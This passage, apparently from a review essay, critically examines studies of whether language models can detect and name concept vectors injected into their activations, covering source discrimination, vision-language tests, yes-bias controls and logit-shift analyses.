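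Singh and colleagues conclude that generic sensitivity to irregularity fully accounts for the models' behaviour. The table supports the weaker part of that claim, that reports of an injection aren't specific to injections. It fits poorly with a uniform anomaly detector, which would respond to a strange sentence about as readily as to a vector, because the model treated 55% of the manipulated prompts as control trials. The sentences may have been milder disturbances than the vectors, since the researchers searched for the most noticeable injection but not for the most noticeable sentence. With Gemma, however, the sentences produced over four times as many reports as the vectors did. An explanation based on anomaly therefore has to allow the size of each anomaly to vary with the model and the wording, and without an independent measure of that size it can fit nearly any result.

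A detector with no information about the source would have to guess, so it would attribute the same share of its reports to injection in every condition. The last column shows that Llama's share was 34% for false alarms and 38% for manipulated prompts, but 52% for injections. If all the trials were independent, the sample would be large enough to rule out chance as the cause of this gap, but detection varies considerably between concepts, so the evidence is weaker than the number of trials suggests. The model may have some information about the source, or it may attribute large disturbances to injection and small ones to something else, which would require no such information.

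The wording of the conversation may have blurred the distinction between the two answers. The options are "thought injection" and "prompt manipulation", but the later question about the concept refers to "prompt-injection or vector injection", which uses "injection" for both. The nearly even split on injection trials (40.2% against 37.6%) is what we would expect if the model knew something had happened but treated the two labels as near-synonyms, or if it had no idea of the source.

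### What a correct or incorrect answer depends on

A model can answer correctly on a prompt-manipulation trial without access to its own activations. It only needs to find "You are obsessed with sushi" in its prompt and recognise this as an attempt to make it talk about a certain word. Llama answered "prompt manipulation" on 27.7% of these trials and on 22.3% of control trials, which contained no such sentence, so it was failing to classify text.

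That failure has at least three possible causes. The model may not connect the sentence with the phrase "manipulate the prompt", because the phrase comes later. It may do what assistants normally do and treat the sentence as a genuine instruction from the user instead of a trick. Or it may answer from an overall impression of strangeness without looking for a cause. The error supports Singh and colleagues' preferred explanation only in the last case. It would help to show the model the same prompts as somebody else's transcripts and ask which of them contain a sentence that pushes a topic. If it can't do this either, we can learn little about introspection from its errors in the original test.

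The visible text causes trouble for success as well. Imagine a model that follows this rule:

1. Look for a sentence that pushes a topic. If there is one, answer "prompt manipulation".
2. Otherwise, if the current state is unusual, answer "injection".
3. Otherwise, answer "control".

The rule gets every trial right if the model reads well and has a good anomaly detector. But "injection" in step 2 means only an anomaly with no visible cause. The model infers the source by elimination, without detecting anything about what caused its activations. Without step 1, an anomaly detector would have to guess between the two interventions and would score 67%, counting all three kinds of trial equally. Llama scored 45% in the table above. The difference between 67% and 100% therefore measures reading comprehension at least as much as self-knowledge.

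Elimination is a legitimate way to work out where a thought came from, and people often use it. Someone who can't get a tune out of their head, for example, might check whether a radio is playing. But if a model can pass the three-answer test by elimination, passing does not settle the question the test was designed to answer.

### Injections close to the input

The layers that Singh and colleagues chose follow a pattern that affects how to read their results, though it plays no part in their argument. They list the best layer for four models in both forms of the test. Six of these eight settings are at layer 2, and the other two are at layers 4 and 8. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers. By contrast, Lindsey's best setting for Claude Opus 4.1 was about two thirds of the way through the model.

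At layer 2, a model has done very little with its input, and the state at a token still mostly reflects which token it is. Adding a vector for sushi there comes close to changing the text, as if the word "Trial" had become partly the word "sushi". Every later layer then processes the altered state as it would any input. The model is asked whether the disturbance came from the prompt or from its activations, but that distinction may hardly exist for most of its layers. Models might distinguish the two sources better if the experimenter injected the vector at a later layer, where no change of wording would produce a similar state, but the search picked the setting at which detection was best.

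Part of the preference for early layers could come from how the researchers set the injection strength. For every model except Gemma, they scaled the vectors to length one and multiplied them by at most 8. The residual stream tends to grow longer as each layer adds to it, so the same injection disturbs it less in later layers. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because a study discussed below scaled its injections to the length of the state they were added to, searched every layer of three models, and still found the best settings at layers 0 and 3.

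*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports the same conclusion. It reports a failed replication of Lindsey's test on the largest Llama 3.1 model, which detected none of the injections in 400 trials and raised no false alarms in 80 control trials. The injections were at layers 70, 84, 90 and 100, all in the second half of the network, and trying finely spaced strengths did not help. Zero detections in 400 trials is compatible with a true rate of at most about 1%. The comparison with the experiment on Llama-3.1-70B is loose because the model size and prompt details differ. Still, reporting injections near the input but not in later layers looks more like a disruption in reading the prompt than detection of a foreign thought.

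### Whether a model has to know the source

Even if a model passed the three-answer test without relying on elimination, Singh and colleagues would not call this introspection in the strong sense. They reserve that term for a second-order process, a computation whose input is a representation of another computation in the same system.

They compare an injection report with sentiment analysis. A model that labels a film review as negative takes the label from its hidden states, as it does everything it writes, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting on its representation of sentiment. A report of an injection could arise in the same way, if a later component responds to an unusual state at one layer and changes the number the model gives. The only difference is that an observer can check the sentiment label against the text of the review but can't check the injection report against any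 text. The two-answer test therefore shows privileged access, which they consider necessary for introspection but far from sufficient.

Psychologists have independent grounds for separating a person's judgement from their monitoring of that judgement. Two people can be equally accurate at a task while one is much better at knowing when they were right, and disrupting prefrontal areas of the brain can impair a person's confidence ratings without affecting their performance. Singh and colleagues ask for comparable evidence in a language model, such as an intervention that disrupts its reports about a state without disrupting the state's other effects. The model's answers alone cannot provide this evidence, because a second-order monitor and a first-order detector may give identical answers on every trial. Singh and colleagues consider the anomaly circuit that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*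 traced in Gemma an important step toward the right kind of evidence, but it could belong to either kind of mechanism.

One version of the paper called source discrimination, the ability to tell injected states from prompted ones, a minimal requirement for second-order processing. A footnote in the current version separates the two. A system that genuinely monitors its states could represent what a state is about without representing how it arose. A model could also name the source correctly without any monitoring, if it has learned to recognise some signature that injections leave.

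The footnote seems right. Someone can be well aware of thinking about sushi and not know that an advertisement on the bus put the thought there, and psychologists since Nisbett and Wilson have found that people are particularly bad at identifying such causes. By the same standard, the three-answer test examines one specific claim, that a model which says "I detect an injected thought" is tracking interventions on its activations, rather than introspection in general. The results count against that claim. Singh and colleagues similarly conclude that the models may have introspective abilities, and that training could probably teach them to separate the two interventions, but that success with two answers is not evidence of such abilities on its own.

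They had also noted that some prompt would very probably put a model into much the same state as an injection does. If so, no model could tell the two apart in every case by examining that state alone. In practice, it would also have to look back at the text.

### Whether noticing an anomaly already counts

In September 2026, Zou, Sun and colleagues replied in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* that anomaly detection and introspection are compatible. They argue that a model that detects an internally caused change has introspective access to it if its report meets Lindsey's criteria of grounding and internality and does not directly translate the change into an answer. An anomaly detector that meets these conditions can be the first stage of introspection.

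The researchers built a task to test the conditions one by one. The model sees ten labelled words. The experimenter adds a concept vector at one of them or at none, and the model must give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The researchers read the answer from the probabilities for the first token of the reply. This addresses internality, because the model has written nothing yet. Within a set of trials, the text stays the same while the correct label depends on where the vector is added, so a model can succeed only if its answer depends on its activations.

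Asking for a position has an advantage over asking for a name, because a vector for bread steers a model toward the word "bread" but should not steer it toward "6". Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Injected position correct | "None" correct on control trials |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

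These rates are averages over six ways of labelling the words, with digits, letters or number words, in order or shuffled. They somewhat overstate the models' ability, because Zou and colleagues had screened thousands of words and kept the 300 concepts that the models located best. The test used 100 of these, with list words that the models had not seen during screening. Some control results were also bad. With shuffled digits, for example, Llama claimed an injection on 26 of the 30 control prompts. Even so, a model that made up injections and placed them at random could not have come near these rates of correct positions, so the reports are grounded in the injections.

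To see whether the models' reports are more than a direct translation, the researchers looked for the attention heads that produce them. They ran each model on the same prompt with and without an injection and copied the outputs of selected heads from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. In each model, they found 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers that affect whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer that affect which position it reports.

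Two experiments show how the gate and router heads work together. In the first, the researchers copied gate outputs from a run with an injection at one word and router outputs from a run with an injection at another. Gemma then named the router's word on 40.1% of trials and the gate's word on 4.9%, and the other two models gave similar results. In the second, the researchers injected a vector but reset the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection. The models then answered "none" much more often, even when the router heads had their outputs from an injected run, so they didn't report the injection's location although that information was available in the network.

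If the disturbance turned straight into a label, there would be no separate step to switch off. So the gate result is good evidence for the third condition as Zou and colleagues state it, though they call it indirect evidence for a representation of the model's own state. It doesn't show that the step is special to self-report. A model asked to find a misspelled word in a list of ten, or to answer "none", could sensibly also use one part to decide whether there is anything to report and another to find the place. Zou and colleagues compare their router heads to heads that other studies found to retrieve information from text. Running the same patches on an ordinary search task would show whether the gate heads have anything specifically to do with internal states.

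The result also comes close to the dissociation that Singh and colleagues asked for, because resetting the gate heads suppresses the report and leaves the location information in place. It would come closer if the model also had to use the altered state for another task. For example, one could ask the model to define or repeat the word at the injected position, and test whether resetting the gate heads removes the reports but leaves that ability intact.

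Zou and colleagues also ran two controls to test simpler explanations. In the first, they replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of equal length, over 180,000 trials per model.

| Model | Reported a position, random vector | Reported a position, no injection | Position correct, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.4% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9% | 30.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.6% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

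The models did not notice the random vectors at all. This is a remarkable result given how strong the injections were. The researchers set their strength relative to the state's own length:

$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert v$$

with α at 3 for Qwen, 6 for Llama and 5 for Gemma. At α = 5, the added vector is five times as long as the state it joins. If the two are perpendicular, the cosine between the new state and the vector is 5/√26, or 0.98, so hardly anything of the original word is left. A detector that responded to the size of a disturbance could not have missed this.

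Zou and colleagues take the result as evidence against a generic anomaly detector. It does rule out a detector that measures only the size of a change, but a detector could respond to changes from any cause and still be more sensitive to some directions than others. Theirs appears to work this way. The researchers found that injections changed the gate heads' inputs by similar amounts whether the models located the concepts well or badly, but the heads picked up the changes much better for the well-located concepts. The comparison with random vectors is also uneven, because only the concepts had been screened for being easy to locate.

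The second control is the closest thing in the study to a prompt-manipulation trial. The researchers injected nothing and replaced one of the ten words with either the concept word or a random word. The models named the replaced position on only 0.9% to 11.1% of trials, and they were not consistently better at this with the concept word than with the random one. This bears on the worry about early layers, because the best injections were at layer 0 in Llama and Gemma and at layer 3 in Qwen, about as near to the text as an injection can get. An actual word in the same place did not have the same effect, so the models are not reacting to the presence of an unexpected word. The vectors came from the last token of a request about the concept, so they differ from the state the word itself would have produced.

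The models might still react to an unexpected situation. One more word in a list of ten unrelated words isn't strange, and Zou and colleagues say that the control does not measure how the models respond to anomalies of meaning in general. "You are obsessed with sushi" is strange, and Gemma-3-27B reported sentences of this kind as injections almost half of the time. So the two studies disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest. Zou and colleagues show that small models can locate a change in their activations through a process with several steps. Singh and colleagues show that larger models, asked whether somebody changed their activations, also say yes when the prompt is merely odd. Both can be true of the same detector. These models can be said to introspect if that means only that a report depends on an internal state in the right way, but not if the report must be right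 about what happened to that state.

Neither study included trials that combined a manipulating sentence with an injection. On such trials, a model that looks for suspicious text first and infers an injection only when it finds none would find the sentence and miss the injection.

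## Varying the input and the injection independently

An experimenter can also manipulate the input and the activations on the same trial. Singh and colleagues used at most one manipulation per trial. In a crossed design, the experimenter chooses the input and the injected concept separately. One trial might combine a picture of a laptop with an injection of "airplane", another might show the laptop with no injection, and a third might inject "airplane" while showing a blank picture. If the model says "airplane" when that concept is injected, the word came from the injection or a lucky guess, because nothing in the picture suggests it.

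Trials with a single manipulation show whether a model can report each source on its own. Crossed trials also show whether one source changes what the model reports about the other. Here are three ways a model might respond to the laptop and the airplane together:

| What the model does | "What do you see?" | "What is the injected thought?" |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the two sources apart | Laptop | Airplane |
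| Names whichever concept is most active | Airplane | Airplane |
| Relies on the picture | Laptop | None, or something that laptops bring to mind |

A model that works by elimination would give the answers in the last row and fail.

### A word injected over an unrelated sentence

Lindsey ran a text version of this design on the Claude models. The vectors come from activations that text produced, so injecting the "bread" vector might make a model hallucinate the word "bread" in its input. To check this, Lindsey paired everyday sentences, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", with unrelated concept vectors, and added each vector only at the sentence's tokens.

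The model then received one of two requests about the same altered sentence. One was "Tell me what word you think about when you read the line below", and the other was to repeat the line. Both ended with "Answer immediately."

Claude Sonnet 4 scored the first request by picking the word most related to the model's answer from a list of the injected word and nine others. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The model passed the copying request only if its reply contained the sentence word for word. Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words and counted a pair as a success only if the model answered both requests correctly.

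Opus 4.1 could do both at intermediate injection strengths, within a limited range of layers. It did best at the same layer as in the detection test, about two thirds of the way through the model. Opus 4 and 4.1 scored highest, but every model scored well above chance at its best setting.

The copying result shows that the injection did not overwrite the text. For a late injection, the network's design may guarantee much of this, because a vector added two thirds of the way through cannot change what earlier layers have already computed. Lindsey suggests that attention heads in early layers may retrieve the text while heads in later layers retrieve the "thought". If so, a model that copies the sentence using the early heads would read it intact. Alternatively, the same layers may hold both kinds of information in different directions. Lindsey finds neither possibility very surprising, and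 is more interested in the fact that the word "think" in the request can direct the model to the injected concept.

The naming result is weaker evidence of introspection because ordinary steering could produce it. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, a LessWrong post, uses the term "causal bypassing" for this problem, in which an intervention produces an accurate report about a state by a route that doesn't pass through the state. The post describes the naming of injected concepts as highly susceptible to it. Without a yes-or-no question first, the model never has to say whether the word came from the sentence or from somewhere else. A model that mistook "bread" for its own association with the sentence would therefore score as well as one that recognised it as foreign.

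The result also depends on the prompt. Lindsey noticed informally that the Opus models did much worse without "Answer immediately", and therefore treats the experiment as proof that the ability exists, not as a measure of how general it is. The phrase may make the model give its first impulse, which is what steering changes. It may also just keep the answer within the token limit. The experiment cut off replies to the naming request after five tokens, so a model that began "When I read this line" would reach the limit before it named anything.

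A useful comparison would use the same injection but ask for a word without mentioning thinking. If the model produced "bread" just as often, the question about thoughts would have contributed nothing to that answer.

### The same design with pictures

*Did I See It or Think It?* (November 2026) includes such a comparison. The researchers tested six vision-language models, which take an image along with text, to find out whether the models can tell an injected concept from something in the image. They relate this to reality monitoring in psychology, which Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017) describe in *Monitoring what is real* as distinguishing internally generated information from information in the external world. An injected concept is internally generated only in a loose sense, because an experimenter put it there.

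In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) studied whether such models keep track of which part of their input a piece of information came from. They manipulated only the prompt. Injection can change the activations while the image stays the same.

The prompt explains that the experimenter injects thoughts on some trials and that an injected thought is separate from the image. The model then fills in three fields: SEEN, one word for the main object in the image; INJECTED, yes or no; and THOUGHT, one word for the injected concept. There are five conditions.

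| Condition | Image | Change to the activations |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | Neutral, or an object | None |
| Injection | Plain gray | Concept vector added while the model writes its answer |
| Conflict | An unrelated object | Same as in the injection condition |
| Image injection | Plain gray in the main tests | Concept vector added at the tokens that represent the image |
| Random | Plain gray in the main tests | Random direction of the same relative size |

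The researchers chose the injection layer and strength for each model using 50 concepts and kept another 100 for testing. Their main score, "clean", requires a yes, the right concept under THOUGHT, and a different answer under SEEN. Since SEEN comes first, this also excludes replies that name the concept before reporting the injection.

Gemma-3-27B did best with injections at layer 37 of 62. It reported 44.7% of these injections, and on 31.3% of trials it gave a clean answer with the exact word. It falsely reported an injection in three of the 972 trials without one. When the researchers also accepted words with similar meanings, the rate of clean answers was 38% on the concepts they had used to choose the setting and 33% on the others, so choosing the setting on those concepts explains little of the result.

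These injections were fairly weak. The injected vector was a fifth as long as the state it was added to. Zou and colleagues used vectors five times as long as the state for a smaller Gemma model, but they injected them at a single token.

Four controls test other explanations for Gemma's answers:

- Random directions of the same relative size produced no reports in 150 trials, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the yeses.
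- The researchers also scored each THOUGHT answer against an unrelated concept. None of these shuffled labels matched, which makes it unlikely that loose scoring or a few favourite words produced the successes.
- To test for an affirmative bias, they injected concepts while asking 100 factual questions whose correct answer is no. Gemma never switched to yes.
- A steering-only baseline used the same injections but left out any mention of thoughts, as the comparison missing from the Claude experiment would have done.

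### What the steering-only baseline shows

The steering-only prompt asks for the main object in the image and "the first single word that comes to your mind right now". Gemma gave the injected word on 5 of 150 trials (3.3%) with this prompt, compared with 47 of 150 (31.3%) under THOUGHT, which asks about injected thoughts. An AI judge that also accepted synonyms found a similar gap, 5.3% against 33.3%. If the vector simply made a word like "airplane" the likeliest choice wherever the model could choose freely, the rates under the two prompts should have been about the same.

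So the question about thoughts makes a large difference, which the simplest version of causal bypassing cannot explain. But the two prompts differ in more than whether they mention introspection. The first word that comes to mind on seeing a gray image can be almost anything, including "gray". After the model has written "INJECTED: yes", it needs a word that a researcher might plausibly have injected. That leaves fewer candidates, so the vector could push the model toward "airplane" without the model recognizing where the concept came from.

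Starting the model's reply with "yes" on every trial would help to test this. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses such a prefill to measure naming separately from a model's willingness to report an injection. If Gemma named the concept as often on trials where it would otherwise have said no as on trials where it would have said yes, correct naming would be little evidence of detection. Another useful baseline would be to ask the model to name any object, which would narrow the choice without mentioning thoughts.

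A single steering-only prompt is also an unreliable baseline because results depend heavily on wording. Gemma made no clean identifications at the same layer and strength with an adapted version of Lindsey's introduction, which asks about injected thoughts just as plainly. Since the rate of clean identifications ranges from 0% to 31% among prompts that ask about thoughts, results may also vary considerably among prompts that don't.

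The baseline is most useful with the other models. In this table, the clean rates count words with similar meanings as correct, while the exact rates count only the word itself.

| Model | Reports an injection | Exact name | Exact name, steering only | Concept reported as seen | Clean, gray image | Clean, object in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% | 22.7% | 34.7% | 2.7% |
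| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.7% | 21.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | 5.3% | not available | 48.7% | 6.7% | 16.0% |

Qwen3-VL-8B reported 92 of 150 injections and named five exactly, or 3.3% of the 150. Ordinary steering is more than enough to account for the five correct names, because the same injections produced the right word on 8.7% of trials when nobody asked about thoughts. If 3.3% were compared only with the 0.7% expected from guessing among the 150 concepts, it would look like a weak ability to identify injected thoughts.

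The model's detections are harder to dismiss. It raised no false alarms in 151 trials and reported only 9.3% of random directions, so it was responding to something about the concept vectors, but it couldn't identify the concepts. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* found the same pattern in text models.

A model can score below the baseline because it rarely reports an injection, rather than because it misidentifies the ones it detects. Qwen3.5-4B's low score mainly reflects its tendency to answer no. It gave the injected word on 21.3% of steering-only trials, the highest rate of any model, but it hardly ever reported an injection, so it had almost no chance to name one under THOUGHT. LLaVA has no baseline because it didn't follow the format of the steering-only prompt.

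### The right concept from the wrong source

Even Gemma often attributed the injected concept to the image. With a gray image, it reported seeing the concept on no trials at an injection strength of 0.1, 22.7% at 0.2 (the strength used in the main test), and 51% at 0.4. A stronger injection may be easier to recognise as a thought, but it also makes Gemma more likely to report an object that isn't there.

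When the image showed an unrelated object, Gemma usually named that object correctly but missed most of the injections. Its detection rate fell from 44.7% to 15.3%, and its clean rate from 34.7% to 2.7%. Photographs and computer-generated pictures had similar effects. Gemma almost never raises false alarms under this prompt, so these figures don't show whether the object made it less sensitive to injections or only raised its threshold for saying yes.

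A model that relies on elimination would behave this way, because a visible object gives it an explanation for whatever is active. The trials in which the injected concept matched the image also fit this account. Gemma nearly always said it saw the object, but with injections at layer 37 it also reported the concept as a thought in only about 1% of answers. The results at layer 33 fit less well, because an unrelated object had much less effect on detection there. Gemma detected 48.7% of injections with a gray image and 45.3% with an unrelated object in view, though it named both the object and the injected concept correctly on only 8.7% of trials.

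To find out where the image interferes, the researchers showed Gemma an object, then, from a chosen layer onward, replaced the activations at the image's tokens with those from a gray image. When the swap began at layer 5 or 15, the clean rate recovered to about 33%. When it began at layer 25 or later, the rate stayed below 3%, and Gemma reported the injected concept as seen on 69% to 77% of trials. By layer 25, the image information that suppresses the thought report had already reached the rest of the network. The researchers suggest that Gemma had encoded that an object was present, and that the injected concept then determined which object it reported. They did not look for a separate representation of "there is an object here", which this explanation requires.

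The other models make different mistakes. LLaVA reported the injected concept as seen on almost half of the trials with a gray image, and its clean rate rose from 6.7% to 16.0% when a real object was in view. Perhaps the object fills the SEEN field and leaves the injected concept for THOUGHT. InternVL appeared to benefit even more, and its clean rate reached 44% at one setting with an object in view. But it also reported an injected thought on 150 of 151 images of objects when there was no injection, so its high score doesn't indicate introspection. A crossed design needs trials that change the image without an injection as much as it needs trials that combine the two.

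In its false reports, InternVL often named things it associated with the image, such as "ripe" for an apple or "happy" for a dog. Gemma did the same on 93% of object images under one paraphrase of the prompt, giving "temptation" for the apple and "loyalty" for the dog. The models generate these associations internally, so it is reasonable to call them thoughts but wrong to call them injected. A full test of source discrimination would therefore need to separate the image, the model's own associations and the experimenter's injection.

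### Injecting into the image itself

The image-injection trials used concept vectors made from activations produced by pictures. When these vectors were added at the image's tokens in layer 21, Gemma said it saw the concept in a plain gray image on 46.7% of trials and never reported an injection. At layer 5, with twice the relative strength, it said it saw the concept on 62% of trials and again reported no injections.

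The researchers count these answers as source errors, but it's not clear that Gemma could have done better. Adding a vector made from pictures of pizza where the network processes the input picture may leave later layers in much the same state as an actual picture of pizza would. Injecting text concepts at layer 2 raises the same problem.

Injecting random directions at the image's tokens had the opposite effect. Gemma reported an injected thought on up to 46% of these trials and never reported seeing the concept. It seems to detect a disturbance that makes no sense as part of an image but to treat one that does as part of the image. We would expect this from an anomaly detector, not from a system that tracks interventions as such. However, the 46% comes from a relative strength of 0.8, four times that of the concept injections at the same layer, and a fair comparison would use equal strengths.

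Some injections go unreported simply because Gemma is reluctant to say yes, even though the concept is available to it. When the prompt asked for INJECTED before SEEN, Gemma reported no injections at layer 37. The researchers then added a second vector at layer 45, built from the difference between injection trials on which Gemma leaned toward yes and those on which it leaned toward no. Gemma now reported 80% of the injections, with a clean rate of 38.7% and one false alarm on 12 neutral images. Under the adapted introduction from Lindsey, the same vector raised reports of an injection from zero to 39%, but it did not correct Gemma's account of where the concept came from. The clean rate reached only 2.7%, and Gemma still listed the concept as seen on 49% of trials.

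The same confusion appears when the prompt doesn't mention thoughts. The researchers asked Gemma to caption 108 photographs while they injected a vector for an object that wasn't in the image. When they injected the vector at the image's tokens, 87% of the captions mentioned the absent object. For example, Gemma described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra. No caption mentioned the object when they injected nothing or a random direction.

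They also asked directly whether the absent object was in the photograph. Gemma wrongly said yes for 7% of the photographs without an injection and for 12% to 19% with one. Injecting an unrelated concept or a random direction had a similar effect, so the increase depended little on what the vector meant. The increase was small, about 5 to 13 photographs, but it complicates the result from the 100 factual questions, where injection never turned a no into a yes. Gemma may be less certain about what is in a photograph than about general facts.

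## Questions whose correct answer is no: testing for a bias toward yes

Injection sometimes made Gemma say that an absent object was in a photograph, but it never changed a no to a yes on questions about plain facts. A question about injected thoughts may be more like the photograph question. Models have little reason to strongly favor either answer, and the prompt usually says that the answer is yes half the time.

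### How a vector can produce a yes and then a name

Before a model picks its next token, it gives every candidate a score called a logit. The gap between two logits determines how likely one token is relative to the other:

$$L = \text{logit}(\text{yes}) - \text{logit}(\text{no}), \qquad \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{no})} = e^{L}$$

Suppose L, the logit for yes minus the logit for no, is −2 for "Do you detect an injected thought?" and −10 for "Is the Earth flat?", and that injecting any vector adds 3 to both. If yes and no are the only possible answers, the chance of a yes rises from 12% to 73% on the first question and from 0.005% to 0.09% on the second. Judged only by its answers, the model would appear to detect most injections while almost never getting the Earth question wrong, even though the injection shifted L by the same amount on both questions.

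Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, raised this objection to Lindsey's check, which counted answers. Godet injected a vector for text in capital letters into Mistral 22B and several smaller models, and asked either whether they detected an injected thought or whether they believed that 1+1=3. As the injection got stronger, L rose similarly on both questions. At a strength of about 6, Mistral said yes to the first and no to the second, so counting answers at that strength would have missed the rise in L on the second question.

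A disturbance could also have this effect without favouring yes. If it made the model less sure of everything, L would move toward zero, which is a move toward yes when the correct answer is no. To distinguish a push toward yes from a loss of confidence, an experimenter needs questions whose correct answer is yes, such as "Is the Earth round?", because the push raises L on these questions and the loss of confidence lowers it.

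If the vector is still active after the model has said yes, it can also lead the model to name the concept. *Introspection or entropy?*, a LessWrong post, calls this concept leakage. On this account, the reply would still satisfy Lindsey's rule that the model must report an injected concept before saying the word for it.

### Fourteen open models

The post tested this account on 14 open models from five families, including Gemma-1B and Qwen-235B. Each trial began with Lindsey's explanation of the experiment. The model then had to answer YES or NO to "Did you detect an injected thought?" or to a factual question such as whether the Earth is flat. The researcher used vectors for 50 nouns at seven depths and five strengths, measured L with and without each injection, and compared the two shifts:

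$$S = \bigl(L_{\text{det}}^{\text{inj}} - L_{\text{det}}^{0}\bigr) - \bigl(L_{\text{fact}}^{\text{inj}} - L_{\text{fact}}^{0}\bigr)$$

A positive S means that injection moves the model further toward yes on the detection question than on the facts.

The average S was +0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.16. The post presents this as mostly bad news for introspection, but scores varied widely between models. Qwen-1.7B scored +4.14 and Llama-3B +3.27, while OLMo-7B scored −2.79 and Qwen-32B −2.83. Because positive and negative scores cancel out, an average near zero doesn't show that no model detects injections. The interval is also much too narrow to reflect the differences between models, so it is little help in predicting how a fifteenth model would score.

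The negative scores are odd because they mean that injection moved a model further toward "yes, the Earth is flat" than toward "yes, I detect a thought". Without an injection, Qwen-32B's L was about −8.9 on the factual questions and −2.4 on the detection question. Injection raised these by 3.55 and 0.72, which is 40% and 30% of the way to zero, so most of its negative score comes from the different starting points. Subtracting one shift from the other would remove a constant push toward yes, but not a proportional loss of confidence. A model could therefore be somewhat sensitive to injections and still get a negative score if its factual answers were much firmer to begin with.

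To find out which kind of disturbance the injection caused, the researcher reversed the questions. The detection question became "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" and the factual questions now asked about obvious truths. Injection moved Qwen-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-235B toward no on the factual questions, as a loss of confidence would. But it moved Gemma-1B toward yes on both kinds of question, and Mistral-123B toward yes on the factual ones. Qwen-14B shifted toward calling a trial a control trial when it contained an injection. The pattern is clearer across individual questions than across whole models. The further L was from zero without an injection, in either direction, the more the injection tended to pull it back toward zero.

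### Where the name comes from

The post also reports a test of whether a model's yes depends on which concept was injected. The prompt now named a concept, as in "Did you detect an injected thought about oceans?", and the researcher injected either the vector for oceans or the vector for something very different, such as masquerades. If a model could detect the content of the injected thought, it should say yes far more readily when the named concept matched. None of the 14 models showed a significant difference.

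The post counts this result as evidence for concept leakage and against introspection. The result does show that the yes isn't specific to the concept, but a model that noticed a disturbance without knowing its content would answer the same way. The researcher also measured only the yes-or-no token, so the test couldn't show whether the vector would have led the model to name the concept.

Switching the vector off before the model replies is a more direct test. Lederman and Mahowald did this with Qwen3-235B in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ending the injection with the last token of the user's message. Detection hardly changed. Mentions of the injected concept fell sharply for injections at layers 50 to 90, but showed no significant difference at layers 20 to 40. Leakage from a still-active vector therefore explains many of the cases where the model names the concept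 after an injection at the later layers. For the earlier layers, the changes the vector has already made to the prompt's activations seem to be enough to produce the name. The model may not be recognising the concept even then, because, as Lederman and Mahowald point out, these lingering effects could also steer the reply.

### The yes shift in Llama-3.1-8B

*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, given Lindsey's prompt, detected and named 20% of injected concepts at the best of many settings, the same rate as Claude Opus 4.1. Over all settings the rate was 3.3%. The sample was also tiny. A later version of the paper lists ten concepts, and with one reply per concept, 20% is two successes.

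The result also did not hold when the question changed. When Llama had to choose between "I have injected a thought about" a given word and "I have not", it was right 60% of the time at its best setting, compared with 50% for guessing. It picked the injected concept from two options about 56% of the time and from ten options about 18% of the time. These figures come from equally few trials and could easily be due to chance.

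In a March 2026 revision, and again in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* in July, the same researchers compared how injection shifted Llama's logits on the detection question and on questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" Across 40 combinations of eight layers and five strengths, the shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999. They differed by an average of 0.006 logits, with an uncertainty of 0.033.

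The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because injections from layer 8 onward hardly moved either answer, and a few large shifts in the earliest layers can produce a high correlation by themselves. The small average difference is better evidence. It is also surprisingly small, given how far apart the two shifts are in many of the models in *Introspection or entropy?*

An appendix to *Introspection Fine-Tuning* interprets the same numbers in the opposite way. It gives the average shift for the control question alone, −0.006, and concludes that Llama's yeses reflect real sensitivity to the injection. But the main text reports that the shifts on the two questions have a correlation of 0.999 and lie on the diagonal. If so, the detection question did not move on average either, and the appendix's conclusion can't be right. The main text's interpretation, that a shift toward yes is no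 evidence of detection in this model, is the consistent one.

### Fifteen thousand trials on two large models

Lederman and Mahowald found almost no general bias toward yes in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B. They wrote 20 questions whose correct answer is no and chose, for each model, the ten concepts whose injections it had detected most often. If a bias toward yes had caused those detections, these concepts' vectors would be the most likely to reveal it. They injected each concept at 15 layers and five strengths, for 750 trials per question and 15,000 per model.

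Without an injection, Qwen wrongly said yes to two of the questions and Llama to one. On the questions each model had answered correctly, injection led Qwen to say yes on an average of 1.8% of trials and Llama on 0.7%. By comparison, at layer 30, where both models detected the most injected thoughts, Qwen reported 54% of them and Llama 32%.

| What the question asks | Yes under injection, Qwen | Yes under injection, Llama | Answer without an injection |
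|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model is especially interested in fruit | 22.7% | 0.7% | Both no |
| Whether snakes have eyelids | 2.9% | 11.2% | Both no |
| Whether the North Pole has penguins | 0.1% | 0.0% | Both no |
| Whether the model is human | 0.1% | 0.0% | Both no |
| Whether a normal house fire can destroy a diamond | 51.5% | 30.1% | Both yes |
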